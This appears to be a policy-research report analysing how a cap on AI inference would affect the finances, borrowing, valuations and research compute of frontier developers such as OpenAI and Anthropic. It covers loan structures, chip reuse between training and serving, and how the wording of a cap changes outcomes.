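OpenAI's revenue covers much less of its costs. Including stock-based compensation, the company lost $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports losses on the same basis of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $12.3 billion on $6.7 billion in the second. All these figures come from press reports of what OpenAI told investors.

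Revenue as a share of all operating costs is a cruder measure than the coverage ratio, but it is available for both companies. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its costs in the first quarter, 35 percent in the second and 43 percent in the third. Anthropic's covered 74, 109 and 97 percent.

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute over the year. If it brings in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, in line with its $50 billion run rate, its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion. Its estimated compute efficiency is therefore 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, which puts its coverage ratio below 0.7 by its own method of counting revenue. Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's revenue by up to two fifths and could bring the ratio's ceiling close to 1, but the extra revenue would go to resellers and could not fund research.

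Free users account for part of the difference. Competition also lowered OpenAI's income, because OpenAI cut the prices of two recent models after companies moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models. The trend improved in the third quarter, but costs grew by $4.5 billion and revenue by $3.3 billion, so OpenAI needed more outside money than in the second quarter.

### What the research money buys

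Final training runs account for a minority of research compute at every developer with usable data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. The rest went into experiments and other research, including models the companies never released.

The Chinese companies' total research spending comes from their listing documents, and the cost of each final training run is an estimate. The estimate divides the number of operations in a run by the speed of the chips and by the share of that speed the run was likely to achieve, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. The comparison matches each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for training before they publish a model.

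The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain, but that figure is too low because the company's total research spending still includes the work on Hailuo. Z.ai's total leaves out chips the company owned, so its true share was probably lower than 12.3 percent. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs, debugging and waiting between tests, so final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

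For Anthropic's recent models, the final training run has become small next to the total bill. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

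Denain and Wu's method for estimating the cost of a pre-training run assumes that the run achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and that an hour on the chip costs $1.50 to $3. Under these assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations takes 80 to 190 million chip-hours and costs $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), so such a run would cost 1 to 6 percent of that. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a model trained with a great deal of it would cost more.

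Kaplan credits better algorithms, rather than larger runs, with most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Money still matters, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments take most of the research compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### How hard a cut in funding would bite

If governments set a cap at today's level and prices did not change, it would at first freeze Anthropic's revenue rather than reduce it. Customers could keep paying for today's research. Revenue could also fall by about 15 percent before the third quarter's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion was gone, if the compute bill stayed the same. Since Anthropic orders most of its compute a year or more ahead, it would save little on chips at first if it served fewer customers.

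Frozen revenue could not pay for growth in Anthropic's compute spending. Compute and infrastructure cost the company nearly five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If that bill grew nearly fivefold again over the next year, it would reach about $48 billion a quarter, almost three times the frozen revenue. Anthropic would have to draw on its reserves, find new capital or let its research compute level off, and its compute commitments would make the last option harder.

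The freeze would come while OpenAI's customers cover only two fifths of its costs. Even if OpenAI kept all its current revenue, it would need more than $10 billion a quarter from other sources to continue at its current size. Dropping free users would narrow that gap but probably not close it.

A developer that had to cut research could protect its final training runs by cutting experiments instead. If it spent 10 of its 100 units of research compute on final runs and lost half its budget, everything else would fall from 90 units to 40. It would still release a model on schedule, and outsiders might not notice the cut for months. Later, each new generation of models would include fewer improvements.

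Gan's square-root model gives a rough estimate of that loss. Halving research compute would slow progress to 71 percent of its original speed, so a year's progress would take about 17 months. Cutting compute by three quarters would halve the speed. Speed falls by less than the budget because a developer with a smaller budget would presumably drop its least promising experiments first and might also waste less chip time. The slowdown would be smaller still if algorithms depend more on researchers' ideas than on the number of experiments.

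Copying could soften the cut for a single developer. Once a leading company has found what works, others can skip many of the experiments that led there. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and by Anthropic's account it also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. Copying helps only while another company is still exploring, so a cap that constrained both OpenAI and Anthropic would slow the discoveries their followers rely on.

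AI systems that do research could further weaken the link between money and progress. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned investors in its amended prospectus that, by its internal estimates, it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. 吕 describes the threshold as a year in which AI helps produce as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic had not concluded that any existing model had reached it. Even past that threshold, AI researchers would run on the same chips as everything else, so a developer short of money could run fewer AI researchers.

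The closest thing to a real test came in the summer of 2026, when Altman announced that OpenAI had paused some frontier reinforcement learning to make sure it met its standards for alignment, security and monitoring. The Next Web notes that the announcement came days before reports of OpenAI's widening losses, and that some observers suspected the company wanted to save money before its share sale. Both motives could have played a part, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how much each one mattered.

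## Whether investors and lenders would still pay if revenue forecasts fell

If its sales were frozen, Anthropic would need outside money to keep expanding, and OpenAI would need it even to stay at its current size. How much an inference cap slowed research would therefore depend on how investors and lenders reacted. Investors and lenders have both financed developers long before sales could justify it. But investors were paying for growth, which a cap would limit, and lenders relied heavily on the creditworthiness of richer companies.

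### Capital that came before customers

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $28 million in 2022, including the first month of ChatGPT, according to a note by You and Bye. Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion in November 2025, when it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. By August 2026, lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to the buildout, according to Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026).

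Investors who pay this early are buying a small chance of owning part of an enormous company. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept growing tenfold every two years, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They call the calculation very naive, but investors can justify paying without expecting that growth. To use invented numbers, a one-in-ten chance of owning a company worth $10 trillion is worth about $1 trillion, even if the company is otherwise worthless.

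A cap at today's level of use would not reduce current sales, but it would rule out most of the very large returns. Early fundraising is therefore weak evidence that investors and lenders would keep providing money under a cap. OpenAI's backers in 2022 could overlook its tiny revenue because no law limited how many customers it might win later.

Some investors might still pay for research under a serving-only cap. A developer could use its own models to design medicines or write software and sell the results, which would not count as serving. But this business is much less proven than selling access to models, and governments could end it by extending the cap to internal inference.

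### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

The largest part of the debt behind Anthropic's buildout is a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a separate company set up for the purpose, which buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt with interest, and the racks serve as collateral. The investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks.

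The lenders pay in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and about $24 billion should be paid out by the summer of 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the value of the chips that secure it.

The loan has three tranches, which are groups of lenders with different claims on the payments. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when Google's TPUs are used more widely, provides a backstop for two of them. The table's details about the buyers and the owner come from 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, which relays a June 2026 Bloomberg report.

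| Source of the money | Amount | Return | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 lenders (banks) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 lenders (insurers and other institutions) | $24 billion | 5.75 percent | yes |
| B lenders | $4.5 billion | 8.5 percent | no |
| Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo (owner) | $0.8 billion | whatever remains | no |

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the racks. The proceeds would go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom would cover any shortfall for them, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders would receive only what was left.

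Suppose Anthropic defaulted after the lenders had paid out the full amount but before they had been repaid anything, and the racks sold for half the debt, or $17.25 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would get all of it, and Broadcom would pay them another $12.75 billion. The B lenders and Atlas would lose everything. The B lenders would recover some of their money only if the racks sold for more than $30 billion, or 87 percent of the debt.

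An inference cap would make such a price unlikely. When one developer fails because of its own mistakes, its competitors may be glad to buy its chips. But under a cap, every developer would need fewer chips for serving, and many might try to sell at once, so the collateral would lose value just when lenders needed it.

The B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because part of it compensates the B lenders for being repaid after the A2 lenders. If the A2 lenders had demanded the B rate, interest on their $24 billion would have been $660 million a year higher, which is less than 2 percent of Anthropic's compute bill at the third-quarter rate of spending.

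Anthropic could therefore afford to borrow without a backstop if enough lenders were willing, but it is unclear whether they would be. Only $4.5 billion of the $34.5 billion came from lenders who relied solely on Anthropic's credit and the resale value of the chips. According to 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, which relays Financial Times reporting, the quality of the A1 and A2 debt depends on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's.

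### Data centers with Google's support

Lenders committed another $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic's computing equipment. At each site a project company borrows the money, builds the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

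Epoch AI describes the arrangement at one site, Lake Mariner. TeraWulf, the developer, borrowed $3.2 billion and promised to fund the completion of the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is finished, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice by five years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

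The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than the A2 chip debt. Hutcheson thinks lenders are charging more because construction could be delayed and Google's support is conditional. That support takes effect for each building only when its lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf.

### Where a fall in serving revenue would land

Anthropic would bear the first losses, because its lease payments do not fall when its sales do. If those payments had to repay all of the chip debt with interest over five years, they would be about $8 billion a year, or 12 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue frozen at that level would easily cover this one lease. But Anthropic would have to make the payments before funding any research it was free to cancel.

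Other companies would lose money only if Anthropic stopped paying. On the chips, Atlas and the B lenders would take losses first, followed by Broadcom. On the data centers, Fluidstack would lose its customer, Google would step in, and the lenders would bear any losses Google's support did not cover.

A cap would therefore mainly affect future loans, with little effect on money that lenders have already committed unless the contracts let them refuse later stages. A default could also move compute to a rival. Google, which trains its own frontier models, could end up with the leases on data centers that developers had built for Anthropic.

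### Compute commitments and suppliers that invest in their customers

Cloud companies also borrow the cost of data centers by showing lenders their customers' compute commitments. At a panel that The Information wrote up as sponsored content, an executive of the cloud company CoreWeave said that capital markets would always finance construction for customers with investment-grade credit, meaning a low risk of default. An executive of Nebius, a competitor, said that Meta had promised to buy any chips Nebius failed to sell, so Nebius could borrow on Meta's credit. Both companies depend on lenders' confidence, so their executives had reason to sound optimistic.

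Estimates of Anthropic's commitments differ because they include different contracts. Tully's $630 billion covers seven contracts in the October prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to twenty years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The later total of $895 billion includes newer purchases and leases.

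Anthropic can cancel about 30 percent of the $630 billion, or $189 billion. Forlini reports that deals with SpaceX, signed between May and October, give Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. If all of these deals let Anthropic leave on 90 days' notice, as the first reportedly did, they make up nearly two thirds of the $189 billion.

Anthropic has also begun to equip its own data centers under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Partners provide the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Suppliers have offered to help finance the infrastructure, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

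Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. OpenAI has similar relationships. Microsoft has joined at least four of OpenAI's funding rounds, including the $122 billion round in March 2026, which Nvidia and Amazon also joined (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

A supplier can afford to invest on terms that other investors would refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip company has paid a net $4 billion for its shares and kept a customer that might otherwise have bought from a competitor.

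A cap would weaken this motive, because developers that could not serve more people would order fewer chips, and their suppliers would gain less from financing the orders. But a supplier that had already made large promises would want its customer to survive. Broadcom might prefer lending Anthropic another few billion dollars to paying out up to $29 billion under the backstop. Suppliers would therefore probably support existing customers for longer than they would finance new capacity.

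The backstops would also be hard to extend without growth. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone call the chip loan the first deal in a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the first loan's cost per gigawatt, that would take about $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would need to back about $600 billion of it. Lenders would trust a $600 billion promise less than a $29 billion one, because an industry-wide slump, which a cap on serving might cause, could force Broadcom to pay on many deals at once.

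### What Anthropic's share price assumes

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Some of its investors had thought that valuation unrealistic, and one had reportedly suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. By December 4 the shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

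| Valuation | Annualized revenue | Value per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 funding round: $965 billion | $47 billion | $21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 listing: $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | $22 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 funding round: $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | $25 |
| Anthropic, December 4, 2026: about $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | $32 |

The last figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's revenue will have grown since the third quarter. OpenAI's figure would fall to about $18 if it counted sales through cloud partners as Anthropic does.

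By a rough calculation, most of Anthropic's listing valuation depends on growth. Its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter is equivalent to about $10 billion a year. If investors paid 20 times that for a business that could not grow, the business would be worth $200 billion. Anthropic's reserves would add about another $200 billion, bringing the total to little more than a quarter of the listing valuation. At that price, Anthropic would have to sell about a sixth of the company to raise another $80 billion, compared with about a twentieth in November.

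Profit would be higher than assumed if scarcity raised inference prices, and lower if Anthropic were still under contract for chips it no longer needed. How long investors expect the cap to last could matter more than either. A buyer who wants a return of 10 percent a year would cut the valuation by about a quarter if the cap delayed all of Anthropic's growth by three years, and by almost three quarters if the cap were permanent.

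A lower share price would not take money out of Anthropic's accounts. Its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026 despite a loss of about $80 billion, which came mostly from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. New shareholders also have little power to make the company cut research. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Business partners mainly hold shares without votes.

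AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares. If Anthropic's share price halved, it would have to issue twice as many shares to give them the same value. It could pay more in cash instead, but that would leave less money for training.

### Government action against Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the American government twice limited Anthropic's sales. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on June 12 to be sure of complying, and restored them on July 1 after the department lifted the restrictions.

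Investors kept funding Anthropic after both events. In May, three months after the order to federal agencies, they invested $65 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $47 billion in May to a reported $65 billion at the end of July, even though its best models had been unavailable for 19 days. In November investors paid slightly more per dollar of revenue than they had in May.

These events were much milder than a lasting cap. Federal agencies were probably a small part of Anthropic's business. The June restrictions affected two models and did not limit sales of the others. Anthropic also did not need to raise money during those weeks. The lenders had agreed to the chip loan a few days earlier, and the share sale was five months away.

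The June withdrawal was harsher than a cap in one respect, because OpenAI and Google could keep selling their best models to Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's revenue still grew, which suggests that customers tolerate a short interruption. But the withdrawal ended before investors had to decide anything, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a limit with no end date.

Anthropic warned share buyers of possible "material revenue losses" from government actions in February and said similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes its warnings that future rules could limit the deployment of its models and that strict Western rules could help competitors in countries with looser ones. An international cap would reduce this second risk if all the important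 countries joined. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Buyers knew of these risks and still paid more than the planned range. This doesn't show that they thought a cap would be harmless. Companies list even remote dangers because investors can sue over undisclosed risks, so a warning gives buyers little information about how likely the danger is.

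Even a serious fear of a cap would be hard to detect in the share price. If buyers saw a one-in-ten chance of a cap that would destroy three quarters of Anthropic's value, they would pay about 7.5 percent less, or $6 a share. The price moved by more than that on the first day of trading, when the shares opened at $111.50, rose to $114.99 and were at about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News.

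### The correction of OpenAI's revenue

The correction of OpenAI's annualized revenue from $70 billion to about $50 billion became public on October 8, 2026. Mills explained that it was mostly due to accounting, but shares in OpenAI's suppliers still fell. CoreWeave lost 8 percent, Oracle 5.5 percent, Broadcom 4 percent and Nvidia 2.9 percent, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). The Nasdaq fell 1.25 percent, although it had opened lower before the news.

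OpenAI had sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by early November it had raised less than half of that, at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). The total had reached $15 billion by November 12, according to *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026), which cites CNBC. OpenAI had by then lowered its target to $20 billion, and it was still struggling to reach that in early December.

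The publicly known revenue figure had fallen by 29 percent and the valuation by 11 percent. But the revenue correction may have caused little of the fall in valuation. The $50 billion figure came from OpenAI's presentation to prospective investors, so they may have known it before the public did. The valuation may also have fallen because technology shares were falling more widely, OpenAI's losses were growing, and Anthropic was about to offer investors an alternative.

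The stagnation that followed more closely resembles a cap at today's level. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below what the company had expected. After the news came out on December 4, CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent. Nvidia's fell 8 percent, but investors were also reacting to a Senate hearing with its chief executive the day before.

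Anthropic's shares hardly moved that day. Investors seem to have treated the stagnation as OpenAI's problem, and the poor reception of its latest model gave them a reason to. A cap would slow all developers at once, so investors could not move their money to the leader. But they might forgive frozen sales more easily under a cap, because the freeze would not mean that a company's models had become worse.

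OpenAI also raised its $122 billion during what its president, Greg Brockman, described as a slowdown in the first half of 2026. Investors probably expected growth to return, and Brockman said it sped up after a new model came out in June. Under a binding cap, a better model could bring in more revenue only if the company raised prices or sold to customers willing to pay more.

If its revenue forecasts fell, OpenAI would have some time to persuade investors and lenders to keep funding it. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would cover nearly three years of spending at the 2026 rate.

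### Whether lending would continue without growth

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, based on the nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's buildout. Hutcheson calls the buildout a good test because lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

The timing is less convincing for the chip loan, which makes up about 70 percent of the total. The lenders completed it in early June, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was already above $47 billion, five times its level at the end of 2025. Only the data center debt, the remaining 30 percent, could have come before that increase. Only the $4.5 billion from the B lenders, 9 percent of the total, came without any promise from Broadcom or Google.

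The conclusion also depends on developers and the market continuing to grow, and an inference cap would stop serving from growing. Lenders have not yet had to decide whether to finance a frontier developer whose sales a government had frozen.

Lenders might still lend to an AI company whose revenue forecasts had fallen, since they need steady payments more than growth. A cap could even make the income of established companies steadier, because newcomers would find it harder to take their customers. Taxi licenses worked this way in cities that limited their number, and banks accepted them as security for loans.

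Anthropic has already promised most of its future income. Its $895 billion of commitments, spread evenly over two decades, would cost about $45 billion a year. Staff, sales and other costs, excluding pay in shares, take about $18 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, about $5 billion would be left for payments on new loans, which is not enough for a second chip lease of $8 billion a year. Most of the committed payments will probably come due in the first decade, which would leave even less for new loans in those years.

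OpenAI has no surplus to borrow against, so its lenders would need a richer company to back its loans. Its suppliers are the most likely to do this, but an inference cap would reduce their own sales.

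## Whether chips taken off serving would be moved to training

An inference cap would reduce a developer's income, but the developer would still have the chips it had already rented. If it owes the rent whether or not it uses them, running experiments on them costs little more than leaving them idle. The cap could therefore speed up research for a while before the lost income slowed it down.

### A speed-up first, a slowdown later

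In the first months of a cap, existing contracts largely determine how much compute a developer has, so it can give its researchers the chips it withdraws from customers. Later it needs new contracts, and with its revenue frozen, it can afford fewer chips than it would have bought without the cap.

A cap at today's level of use would free no chips immediately, but chips the developer had ordered for future customers would become available for other uses as they arrived.

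Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, split evenly between serving and research (the numbers are invented). Without a cap, its compute would double every year. Governments cap serving at 50 units. The developer's compute still doubles in the first year because of contracts it has already signed, but after that it cannot pay for any growth. The last column of the table uses the square-root rule from Gan's model, in which quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress.

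| Time since the cap | Research compute without the cap | Research compute with the cap | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 150 | about 1 month ahead |
| 2 years | 200 | 150 | about 1 month ahead |
| 3 years | 400 | 150 | 2 months behind |
| 4 years | 800 | 150 | 7 months behind |

The developer's lead peaks at a little under two months and disappears after about two and a half years. A cap that halved serving on the first day would free more chips, and the lead after one year would be nearly three months. In this example, if governments lifted the cap after two years, they would have sped up research slightly, but the developer would then own or rent fewer chips for its next models.

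The example assumes a sudden stop in funding. If investors kept paying for some growth, the slowdown would come later and be milder. If the developer gave up some of its chips to save money, the early speed-up would be smaller.

### Which chips can do both jobs

Nearly all the chips that frontier developers use can both train and serve models. Nvidia's data center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are accelerators, processors built to multiply large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the computation in both training and serving. Despite their name, Trainium chips also run finished models. Google introduced its Ironwood TPU in 2025 as a chip designed for inference but also offers it for large training runs.

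Training and serving differ in how much the chips have to communicate. In pre-training, thousands of chips work on one model, and they have to combine their corrections after every small step before starting the next. One slow connection can hold up all of them. Serving a customer usually takes a single server or rack. Ord notes that developers can therefore spread serving over many locations, while training benefits from having the chips in one data center.

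Training a model also takes more memory than serving it, because the chips have to store intermediate results and a running record of past corrections as well as the model itself. Chips serving the model mainly have to hold it and the text of the conversations in progress.

Chips scattered over many serving sites would be hard to combine into one large training run. But the final training run takes a minority of research compute, between about a tenth and a quarter by Epoch AI's estimates, and most experiments are smaller. A developer could move those experiments to the scattered chips and keep its best-connected data centers for the final run.

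Chips built only for inference are harder to reuse for training. Groq designed its first chip to keep the model in very fast on-chip memory, but each chip has only 230 megabytes of it, so even a mid-sized model needs hundreds of chips. Such chips are of little use for pre-training, though they could still generate training data or run AI agents for the developer's own researchers, since both are inference.

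Software also limits how easily work can move between types of chip. Code that runs well on an Nvidia GPU needs substantial changes to run well on a TPU. Anthropic has built a system that assigns its work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud companies. Its prospectus describes years of heavy investment in that system, Forlini reports. A smaller developer without such a system would take longer to find research work for the chips it took off serving.

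Some serving runs on chips that the developer does not control. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), serving Claude on the cloud companies' own platforms took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025, which would be about a quarter of its serving compute. Anthropic pays for these chips but may not be able to move them to research. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. A cap on Microsoft's serving would therefore free chips for Microsoft and leave OpenAI's budget and research compute largely unchanged.

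### Evidence that developers shift capacity

Developers already use the same chips for training and serving at different times. Ord describes how the chips that train a frontier model can then run many copies of it, a number Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put at "millions". A cap would require moving chips from serving to training, which uses the same hardware.

Chips have also moved between companies. In May 2026 Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a data center that xAI had built for its own models. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, links the deal to Anthropic's shortage of capacity. Serving Claude strained that capacity most when Europeans and Americans were both at work, and Anthropic had begun counting use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits.

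Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in a half-year when the company rationed subscribers' usage. Technical obstacles may have kept Anthropic from moving more chips to serving, but the split suggests that it valued research compute highly even when customers wanted more. A company with those priorities would probably give its researchers any chips freed by a cap.

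Serving's share of OpenAI's compute spending rose from about a quarter in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI collected. This is weaker evidence that chips move between uses, because OpenAI's total compute quadrupled that year. It could have given most of its new chips to serving without moving any old ones.

### How the largest developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives the best public estimates of who uses the world's AI chips. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many simple operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3.

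| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI estimate is better grounded than most because OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a rival look small. H100 equivalents also don't account for memory and networking, so a fleet with more of them is not necessarily better for large training runs.

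Epoch AI gives a split between research and serving only for OpenAI, at roughly half each in 2025. If that split still held in December, halving OpenAI's serving would have released about 440,000 H100 equivalents, more than its entire fleet of about 390,000 a year earlier. Dropping all free users would have released nearly as much compute as halving serving, since free users accounted for 40 to 50 percent of serving compute.

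If a third of Anthropic's compute goes to serving, moving half of that to research would increase its research compute by 25 percent, compared with 50 percent at OpenAI.

Google and Meta do not publish a comparable split, and their frontier labs share chips with the companies' other businesses. Google expected just over half of its machine learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, according to Epoch AI. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. If a cap covered those systems, Meta would lose some advertising revenue but could move the freed chips to its frontier lab.

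### The rest of the world's AI compute

The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The central estimates of their use add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide if new chips take three months to install, so the developers' share was 38 percent. If installation takes six months, about 12 million were in operation and the share was about half.

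Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but it names smaller language model developers and companies that serve open-weight models as likely users, along with work on images, sound, biology, robotics and recommendations. A worldwide inference cap would restrict many firms that don't train models near the frontier. Restricting those firms would cut service to their customers without slowing frontier research.

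The cap might even help frontier research by freeing chips at other firms. If a worldwide serving cap released a tenth of the roughly 10 million H100 equivalents that the five developers did not use, that would be a million, not far short of Anthropic's whole fleet at the time. Long-term contracts cover much of this compute, but Epoch AI points out that a leading developer may buy out other users, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. With less demand for serving, rents would fall, and developers with cash could get research chips that were unavailable to them before.

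### How the wording decides the outcome

Much of modern AI research consists of running models, so the effect of a cap depends heavily on whether it counts developers' own inference as well as their customers'. Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training. He was not writing about caps, but the distinction suggests that a cap on serving alone would push developers toward using more inference in training.

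Inference during training includes the attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data. To make synthetic data, a developer lets a model spend a long time on mathematical proofs or computer programs, checks the results, and adds the best ones to the next model's training text. AI agents that write code and run experiments for a developer's researchers also use inference, even when none of their output goes into a training set.

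Ord also describes a loop that uses inference more intensively, in which a developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, playing 29 million games against itself over 40 days. Within 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It is unclear whether the loop would work as well for language models. It might stall early, and Ord notes that no developer had yet been seen to use it successfully with them. But a serving-only cap would leave chips free for anyone who wanted to try.

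The table compares the three kinds of cap for the same developer with 100 units of compute. In each row below the no-cap row, the developer keeps 30 units for customers.

| Cap | Serving | Internal inference | Other research | Idle or switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Serving-only, ceiling of 30 | 30 | 28 | 42 | 0 |
| All-inference, ceiling of 40 | 30 | 10 | 15 to 60 | 0 to 45 |
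| Total-compute, ceiling of 80 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |

Customers lose the same 20 units under every cap. Under the serving-only cap, all 20 go to research, which grows by 40 percent. Under the total-compute cap, research stays at 50 units, but it would shrink to 30 if the developer maintained service to customers instead.

The effect of the all-inference cap is the hardest to predict. The cap halves internal inference and leaves up to 60 units for work that involves no inference, mainly pre-training. If the developer's other research needs internal inference in the same proportion as before, it can use only 15 of those units and the other 45 sit idle. If the developer can switch to much larger pre-training runs, it can use all 60.

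Larger pre-training runs would need more good text. Ord reports that the internet has about 30 times as much text as GPT-4 was trained on, but that much of it is poor quality. Developers make up for this with synthetic data, which requires inference, so a cap on all inference would also limit pre-training indirectly. Alternatively, a developer could keep its internal inference at 20 units and serve customers with the other 20, which would cut customers' service by more than half without reducing its researchers' inference.

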